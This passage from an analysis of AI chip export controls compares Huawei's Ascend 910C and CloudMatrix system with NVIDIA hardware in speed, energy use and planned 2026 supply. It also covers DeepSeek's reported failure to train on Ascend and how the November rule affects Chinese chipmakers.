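Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis calculated in 2025 that the system had about 1.7 times the computing power of NVIDIA's 72-GPU GB200 rack and used about four times as much electricity. Each chip is therefore about a third as fast as the GPUs in the rack, and each calculation takes over twice as much energy. The extra energy use matters less in China than elsewhere because the country has plenty of electricity.

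Software and reliability have been harder to replace. According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips in 2025 but couldn't complete a successful run, even with Huawei's engineers on site. It went back to NVIDIA chips for training and used Ascend for inference.

Supply is also limited. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. Each has a third of the speed of a Blackwell GPU, so together they would match about 200,000 Blackwells. That is less than half of what the November rule might take away, if the gigawatt estimate is right and most of the GPUs affected are Blackwells. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, because it gives them fewer ways to show that an advanced chip falls outside the controls.

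A Chinese company that moves its inference to domestic chips such as Ascend can keep its NVIDIA GPUs in China for large synchronous pretraining runs.
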